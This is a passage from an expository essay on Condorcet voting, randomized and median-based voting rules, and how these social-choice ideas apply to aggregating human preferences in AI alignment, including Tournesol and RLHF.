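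Real elections rarely lack a Condorcet winner. Of the 439 elections that Foley and Maskin cite, only three did. Their figures include 185 American ranked-choice elections between 2002 and 2022 in which nobody had a majority of first choices. All but two of these had a Condorcet winner, and the exceptions were a city council race in Minneapolis and a school board race in Oakland. All but one of 155 such elections in New South Wales also had a Condorcet winner, as did all 99 elections from British organizations and the American Psychological Association.

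None of these elections used Condorcet voting, however. Foley and Maskin note that a different rule might change how people vote and, perhaps more importantly, who decides to run. They list how serious strategic voting is in practice as an open question. Honest cycles seem to be rare, but we cannot tell from these figures how often voters would create false ones if they had a reason to.

### Accepting a winner drawn by lot

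Voters may find it hard to accept a president chosen by lot, and even Gibbard thought random dictatorship left too much to chance. The RCVS uses chance more sparingly. In a two-candidate race, a candidate with 51% support is certain to win, whereas random dictatorship gives that candidate only a 51% chance. When there is a cycle, a majority prefers someone else to the winner, whether or not the winner is chosen by lot. If the cycle is perfectly symmetrical, only a lottery treats the candidates equally.

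This defence is weaker when the cycle is lopsided. In the earlier example, the sign-based rule gives b a 1/3 chance although nearly everyone prefers a. Brandl and colleagues note that most familiar rules would elect c, and that the Borda count, which awards points for each position on a ballot, would elect a. They think no reasonable rule without chance would elect b. If the draw picked b, it would be hard to persuade the public that the rule had worked properly. The margin-based lottery makes that outcome unlikely, but it protects less well against blocks of liars.

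Another problem with using the lottery as a deterrent is that it punishes honest voters along with those who lie. If the seven voters in Hoang's example lie anyway, the eight honest voters also face a 1/3 chance that z wins, although 13 of the 15 voters actually prefer y to z.

One way to avoid the draw is to use the lottery only to make a shortlist. The website described in BipartiVox's *Free & Simple Online Condorcet Voting* does this for associations and other small groups. If there is no Condorcet winner, voters score the candidates who could win the lottery, and the highest average wins. The site presents this as possibly the best current method, but it brings back the problem of strategic voting, which Hoang's lottery was meant to solve. Suppose the seven liars create their false cycle and then give x 100 points and the others none, while everyone else gives 100 to their first choice,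 50 to their second and none to their last. Then x gets 850 points, y gets 700 and z gets 350, so the liars elect their favourite without any risk. The other voters could prevent this only by exaggerating their own scores.

### Ranking 19 candidates

Peyre worked through the practical difficulties of Condorcet voting with 19 candidates. Few voters would want to rank them all, so he suggests allowing ties and partial rankings. In Alaska, about 30% of voters ranked only one of the three candidates. Hoang writes that his results extend easily to ballots with ties and partial rankings. Peyre also proposes leaving the 171 head-to-head comparisons on each ballot to machines and checking only the essential ones by hand.

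Ranked ballots also create a less obvious problem for the secrecy of the vote. There are about 121 million billion ways to rank 19 candidates, so a voter can "sign" a ballot by putting the minor candidates in an agreed order. Someone who had bought or coerced the vote could then look for that order during the count. Peyre proposes organizing the count so that nobody can read these signatures. For instance, polling stations could publish only the totals for each pair of candidates, which is all the RCVS needs.

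Condorcet thought his method was impractical unless there were only a few candidates. For larger elections he proposed what is now called approval voting, in which each voter lists every candidate who seems worthy of the post and the candidate on the most lists wins. Still, Peyre gives two modern examples of Condorcet voting. The Debian project, which develops a version of the Linux operating system, uses it regularly, and a 2016 public consultation used it to help choose a name for the French region formed by merging Languedoc-Roussillon and Midi-Pyrénées.

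### Majority judgment

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed majority judgment, in which voters grade each candidate on a scale such as "very good" to "bad" instead of ranking them, and the candidate with the best median grade wins. It needs no lottery because grades cannot form a cycle. According to Université Grenoble Alpes' *Majority judgment*, its inventors also wanted a rule that lets voters express their opinions fully, discourages strategic voting, and never changes the order of two candidates when another enters or leaves. Les Maths en Scène's *Choisir ensemble en évaluant les candidats* (2026), an exhibition panel, says it resists strategic voting well and lists uses in French associations, a left-wing primary in 2022 and wine competitions.

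Peyre shows that the median follows from Condorcet's reasoning. Suppose nine jurors give a candidate 9, 3, 11, 11, 6, 10, 12, 4 and 11 out of 20. A majority thinks the candidate deserves at least 10, but only four jurors think at least 11, so the right grade is 10, the median. The juror who gave 12 cannot raise this grade by giving 20, and could lower it by giving 5 but would not want to if this grade were all that mattered. In an election, however, candidates compete, so a voter who thinks two leading candidates are both good can call one of them bad to help the other. The median limits the effect of exaggeration but does not remove the incentive to exaggerate.

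Its critics object more to the winners it can choose. Renard (2023), in *Faut-il se méfier du jugement majoritaire ? (I)*, showed that the rule can elect a candidate whom one voter prefers while 100 prefer the opponent. The following grades have this effect:

| Voters | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Very good | Excellent |
| 50 | Reject | Poor |
| 1 | Very good | Poor |

The median is "very good" for A and "poor" for B, so A wins. In a second article, *Jugement majoritaire (II)*, Renard (2023) argued that the median can favour polarizing positions and neglect part of the population. If 51% of voters call a candidate "excellent" and 49% reject them, the median is "excellent", and the candidate defeats one whom everybody calls "very good". Condorcet's method would make the same choice between these two candidates alone, by 51% to 49%, so this criticism also applies to the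 RCVS.

Jean-François Laslier, who helped prove that the maximal lottery is unique, also criticized majority judgment in *L'étrange « Jugement Majoritaire »* (2017). Balinski complained in *Réponse à des Critiques du Jugement Majoritaire* (2018) that Laslier had described the method and its properties very strangely. Laraki answered the critics more generally in *Pourquoi le jugement majoritaire* (2022), arguing that every voting rule has paradoxes, so counterexamples alone cannot decide between rules.

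That is fair, but the two rules differ on more than isolated paradoxes. Majority judgment may not elect the Condorcet winner, and nearly all the real elections above had one. Avoiding a rare lottery is a poor reason to give up the guarantee that the Condorcet winner is elected if one thinks that candidate should win, though the guarantee matters less to someone who thinks grades reveal more than rankings. Hoang later used medians in his work on AI, but to combine people's scores rather than to elect anyone.

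### How far the winner can be from the voters

Distortion is another way to judge a voting rule. It treats voters and candidates as points in a space, where voters prefer nearer candidates. A rule uses only the voters' rankings, so it cannot always find the candidate closest to them on average. Still, a Condorcet winner's average distance from the voters is at most three times that of any other candidate.

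To see why, let x be the Condorcet winner and y any other candidate, and write d(i,y) for the distance from voter i to y. Since x has a majority over y, we can pair each voter j who prefers y with a different voter i who prefers x. Voter i is at least as close to x as to y, so x and y are at most 2d(i,y) apart. Voter j's distance to x is therefore at most d(j,y) + 2d(i,y). Adding i's own distance, which is at most d(i,y), gives a total for the pair of at most

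3d(i,y) + d(j,y)

This is no more than three times the pair's total distance to y. Any remaining voters prefer x, so the same limit holds for the whole electorate.

When there is a cycle, the margin-based lottery keeps the average distance within the same factor of three. No rule that always elects a Condorcet winner can guarantee a lower factor. For example, suppose x is at 0 and y is at 2 on a line, with just over half the voters just below 1 and the rest at 2. The majority elects x, at an average distance of about 1.5, compared with about 0.5 for y. A coin flip between the two would lower the average to about 1.

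Rules with a limit below 3 must therefore sometimes give a losing candidate a chance even when there is a Condorcet winner. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* describes a rule that gets slightly below 3 by picking the winner at random, with equal chances, from a short list whose length does not grow with the number of candidates. Such a draw would be easy to carry out in public, but voters would have to accept it in some elections where the RCVS would elect the Condorcet winner without one.

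## From elections to aligning AI

After the 2017 article, Hoang turned to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people want them to. People want different things, so alignment also requires a way to combine their preferences. Hoang's work on this problem uses medians instead of lotteries. Other researchers brought maximal lotteries into the field, and they use the margin-based version to train language models.

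### Hoang's roadmap

Hoang's *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (2020), the revision of a 2018 paper, divides the alignment problem into five jobs and gives each to an imaginary character. Erin collects data, Dave infers the probable state of the world from it, and Charlie scores how desirable each possible state is. Bob turns the scores into rewards, and Alice chooses the actions that earn the most reward. For example, Alice could be YouTube's recommendation system, whose actions are the videos it suggests.

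Hoang turns to voting to address how Charlie should score states of the world that people disagree about. He recalls the theorems of Arrow and of Gibbard and Satterthwaite, and advises against demanding too much of any voting rule. He cites his 2017 article in a single clause, as an example of using randomness to preserve some desirable properties, and then discusses majority judgment. Under this rule, Charlie would collect everyone's scores for each state of the world and take the median, or some other fixed quantile, as the group's score.

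Hoang doesn't say why he prefers this to a lottery. One likely reason is that Bob needs a number for every state of the world to set the rewards, while the RCVS only picks a winner. The number of options is another obstacle, because an algorithm with d parameters has about 2^d possible versions, far too many for people to vote on. Just 20 parameters give about a million versions, which the RCVS would have to compare in some 550 billion pairs.

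Medians have a problem too, because one person's score of 5 may not mean the same as another's. Standard utility theory doesn't provide a common scale, since doubling all of a person's utilities, or adding ten to each, leaves their preferences unchanged.

Hoang sees promise in "virtual democracy", in which each person answers a limited number of questions, a computer learns a model of that person's preferences, and the models vote on people's behalf. Other researchers had already tried this on dilemmas for self-driving cars, kidney donation and the distribution of donated food. But a model of what people choose may be a poor guide to what they want. Someone may watch a cat video while wishing they preferred mathematics videos. Hoang calls this second-order preference a volition, and would like Charlie to combine the volitions we would have if we were better informed. In an election, by contrast,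 an honest ballot reports the voter's own current ranking. Hoang acknowledges that people may reject judgments that a computer attributes to their better selves.

### Tournesol and Solidago

In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) describe an attempt to put part of this programme into practice. They argue that nobody should trust an algorithm trained on uncontrolled data, because anyone can feed it misleading examples. Their website, Tournesol, therefore collects judgments about which YouTube videos deserve a wider audience. A contributor picks two videos and moves a slider towards the better one. Contributors can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, such as reliability and clarity. The team chose comparisons over scores because they feared contributors would overuse the extreme scores, and that a video with strict reviewers would look worse than one with lenient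 reviewers.

Since September 2023, a system called Solidago has turned these comparisons into scores. In *Solidago*, Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024) report more than 10,000 active users, 35,000 videos and 190,000 comparisons, so the average video appears in about 11 comparisons.

Solidago first assigns each account a trust score. An email address from an organization where fake accounts are hard to create, such as the World Health Organization, gives an account a score of 1. Trusted users can vouch for others, who receive less trust. Accounts without trust still get some voting weight, but the total weight they add on any video cannot exceed 2 plus a tenth of the trusted weight. If ten verified users have publicly rated a video, a thousand fake accounts share a weight of 3.

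Solidago then calculates each user's personal scores with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores predicts the result of a comparison. A user who has compared only excellent videos will still give some of them low scores, a problem Hoang raised in the roadmap. Solidago therefore uses videos that several users have scored to stretch or shift each user's scale to match those of the 100 most active trusted users. This makes scores more comparable, but requires treating some of the disagreement between users as a difference in scale.

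Solidago combines the personal scores by letting each user pull a video's overall score towards their own. However extreme a user's score is, their pull cannot exceed their voting weight, and a weak force also pulls the overall score towards zero. At this stage, adding or removing one fully trusted account changes the result by at most 0.1, or about 10 points on the published scale from −100 to 100. In simulations, a tighter limit made the scores more resistant to untrustworthy users, while a looser one made them more accurate when most users were trustworthy.

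By design, users who want a lower score pull four times as hard as those who want a higher one, so the result is close to the 20% quantile instead of the median. (The published formula swaps the two weights, which would give the 80% quantile.) The lower quantile avoids Renard's objection that a median can reward polarizing candidates, but it abandons Condorcet's standard, because a video that a narrow majority prefers can now score below one that everyone finds good.

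### False reports without a lottery

When people vote on a single number, as in Peyre's jury example, taking the median gives them no reason to lie if all they want is a result close to their own opinion. Problems arise when they vote on several numbers at once, such as the parameters of an algorithm. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, including Hoang, studied the geometric median, a common extension of the median to this case, in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021).

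Each voter reports a point in space, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. It can be pictured as the point where the voters' pulls cancel out, if each voter pulls with one unit of force. Reporting a more distant point doesn't increase a voter's pull, so a minority cannot move the result wherever it wants. But a voter can change the direction of their pull by reporting a false point. In an example with three voters, one voter lies and brings the result almost 1.15 times closer to the point they actually prefer.

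The four authors proved that this factor has no upper limit in the worst case, but the worst cases require an unusual arrangement of opinions. With many voters whose opinions follow a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, the possible gain is limited, and the limit depends on how unevenly opinions are spread. When one issue divides voters much more than the others, a voter can gain by reporting a position closer to the main line of disagreement. If everyone does this, the reports look even more polarized and the incentive to lie grows.

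Taking the median of each number separately gives no individual a reason to lie, but it can produce a useless answer. If three people each want to spend the whole budget on a different project, then two of the three want to spend nothing on each project, so all three medians are zero. The geometric median gives each project a third of the budget.

Hoang thus kept his concern with false reports from voting but not his earlier solution. The RCVS deters liars by making the result uncertain, while these methods limit each person's influence on it. They don't depend on how people feel about gambles, but they lack the RCVS's guarantee against large blocks of liars when there is a Condorcet winner. The Tournesol paper calls its method only "somewhat strategyproof".

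### How comparisons train a language model

Training language models raises the same problem of combining opinions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns a score for each response, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores, while a penalty keeps it close to its earlier behaviour.

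This procedure is a voting rule in disguise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain why. Let r(y) be the score of response y, P(y ≻ z) the share of raters who prefer y to z, and σ the function that turns a difference in scores into a predicted share. With unlimited data and a separate score for each response, the best-fitting scores satisfy

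average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z)

The right side is y's average success against the other responses. The left side rises with r(y), so the reward model ranks responses by average success, as the Borda count does.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate the consequences with five people choosing a favourite colour. Two rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the Condorcet winner, but red has the highest Borda score, with 7 points to blue's 6. If green is not an option, blue wins under both rules.

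When the majorities form a cycle, no set of scores can agree with all of them, because r(x) > r(y) > r(z) > r(x) is impossible. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that when there is no cycle, some set of scores agrees with every majority. Ordinary training may still not produce those scores, as the colour example shows.

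Liu and colleagues also calculated how likely cycles are if each rater draws a ranking at random from the same distribution. As the number of responses grows, a cycle somewhere among them becomes almost certain, and a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely. With three raters, the chance of a Condorcet winner roughly halves whenever the number of responses quadruples. This could matter a great deal, because a language model can write an enormous number of responses. But random rankings exaggerate how often elections lack a Condorcet winner, and we can't infer from the calculation how common cycles are in real raters' comparisons.

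### Alignment as a maximal lottery

Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, doesn't use the reward score. It trains a language model in a game against another model, where the goal for each is to produce the response that raters are more likely to prefer. At equilibrium, neither can gain by changing how often it gives each response.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that, without the penalty for changing the model's behaviour, this equilibrium is a maximal lottery over the possible responses. The result still holds if some raters are indifferent, provided those raters choose at random.

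They tested the idea on three copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One copy was the reward model, another learned from its scores, and the third learned by playing a game against itself. The prompt asked for a favourite colour, and the training data were 2,048 comparisons drawn from an imaginary population. With the five voters above, the reward-trained model almost always answered red and the game-trained model almost always answered blue. Without green, both answered blue. When preferences formed a perfect cycle, the game-trained model gave each colour about a third of the time, and the reward-trained model always answered green. These experiments confirm that the training methods behave as the theory predicts, but they used only three one-word answers and known preferences, so they show little about ordinary conversations.

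The payoff in this game depends on the size of each majority, so the result is the margin-based lottery. Hoang's guarantee against blocks of liars therefore does not apply, and raters could gain by telling the same lie as the seven voters in his 15-voter example. The consistency theorem of Brandl, Brandt and Seedig does apply, because it is about the margin-based lottery.

A game could instead use only the direction of each majority, as Hoang's does. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, worked out which payoffs always select a Condorcet winner. The payoff for losing a comparison must be lower than for a tie, and the payoff for winning must be at least as high as for a tie. Hoang's sign-based payoff meets this condition and leads to a mixture of responses whenever there is no Condorcet winner, so it could be used in principle. But it jumps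 from −1 to +1 when support crosses 50%, so a tiny error in estimating a close contest can reverse it.

Shi and colleagues also found that, in general, no smooth payoff based on pairwise preferences can make the model in such games match a chosen distribution of responses, such as one that reflects the division of opinion among raters. A maximal lottery doesn't reflect that division when there is a Condorcet winner, because the model then always gives that response, however narrow its majorities.

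### The case for ordinary reward training

Whether red is the wrong answer in the colour example depends on what the model should aim for. Everyone ranks red first or second, while two of the five people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues point out that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over those that a narrow majority likes but others strongly oppose. Critics reply that this can reward bland responses.

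Developers can also change the rule while still using reward scores. Many collect several opinions on each pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks responses by how many head-to-head comparisons they win, which puts a Condorcet winner first. In a perfect cycle all the responses tie, so a correctly fitted reward model would leave their relative frequencies as they were before training. The model that always answered green had instead amplified a small accidental difference in scores.

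One stronger argument against reward training is that it can lose more benefit than the maximal lottery in the worst case. Suppose each rater assigns every response a value between 0 and 1, and a number η measures how reliably raters choose the response they value more. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Gölz and colleagues for large η. In the worst case, the best response is worth about η/2 times as much to the average rater as the maximal lottery's choice, and no other rule based on the same anonymous comparisons can guarantee a better ratio. For reward training without the penalty, the worst-case ratio is at least about η. The lottery keeps its advantage when a penalty limits how far the model can change, if we compare it with other models that change no more than it does.

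Reward training can also fail on unanimous preferences. A real reward model calculates all its scores from shared parameters, so it cannot score each response independently. Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which every rater prefers one response to another, but the best-fitting model ranks the two in the opposite order.

Near-copies of a response can change the result under both Borda and maximal lotteries. Language models produce many versions of the same answer, and their number alone can change the Borda ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy for reward training that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. Maximal lotteries are immune to exact copies but not to slight variations. For example, if response a beats response b by 50.1% to 49.9%, the lottery always selects a. A rewording of b that wins over another 0.2% of raters would beat a, and if it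 also beats the original b, the lottery would always select the rewording.

### Other ways to stop raters from lying

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, offer an alternative to maximal lotteries that resists false reports even when people maximize expected utility. In their model, an AI system faces many separate choices between two options, and people vote on each one. A person's total benefit is the sum of the benefits from each choice, and a vote affects only the choice it concerns, so nobody gains by lying. Gibbard's theorem does not rule this out because the model restricts the preferences people can have.

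Random dictatorship is strategy-proof here too, and a single AI model can reproduce its average effects without a lottery. But the approach assumes that a fixed list of features captures everything people care about, and it doesn't address how to learn their preferences from imperfect data. For that, Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Kleine Buening and colleagues that is approximately strategy-proof. Like Hoang's work since 2017, it limits the effect of lies by using a median, in this case of several estimates.

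### Voting theory beyond training

Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, should guide how AI developers handle conflicting feedback. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to the whole development process. By the time raters compare a model's responses, a few people have usually already decided whether to build the system, which data to use and what it should optimize. Bachmann and colleagues want the people affected to have a say in these decisions too, and they would use standards from voting theory to judge how well those people's views are combined.

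Bachmann and colleagues don't recommend a particular voting rule, and they accept that most people would need to deliberate or rely on expert representatives before expressing a view on something like a model's architecture. Some groups may also deserve more weight than others on a given decision. The researchers think the public should set those weights democratically too, perhaps through a council advised by experts.
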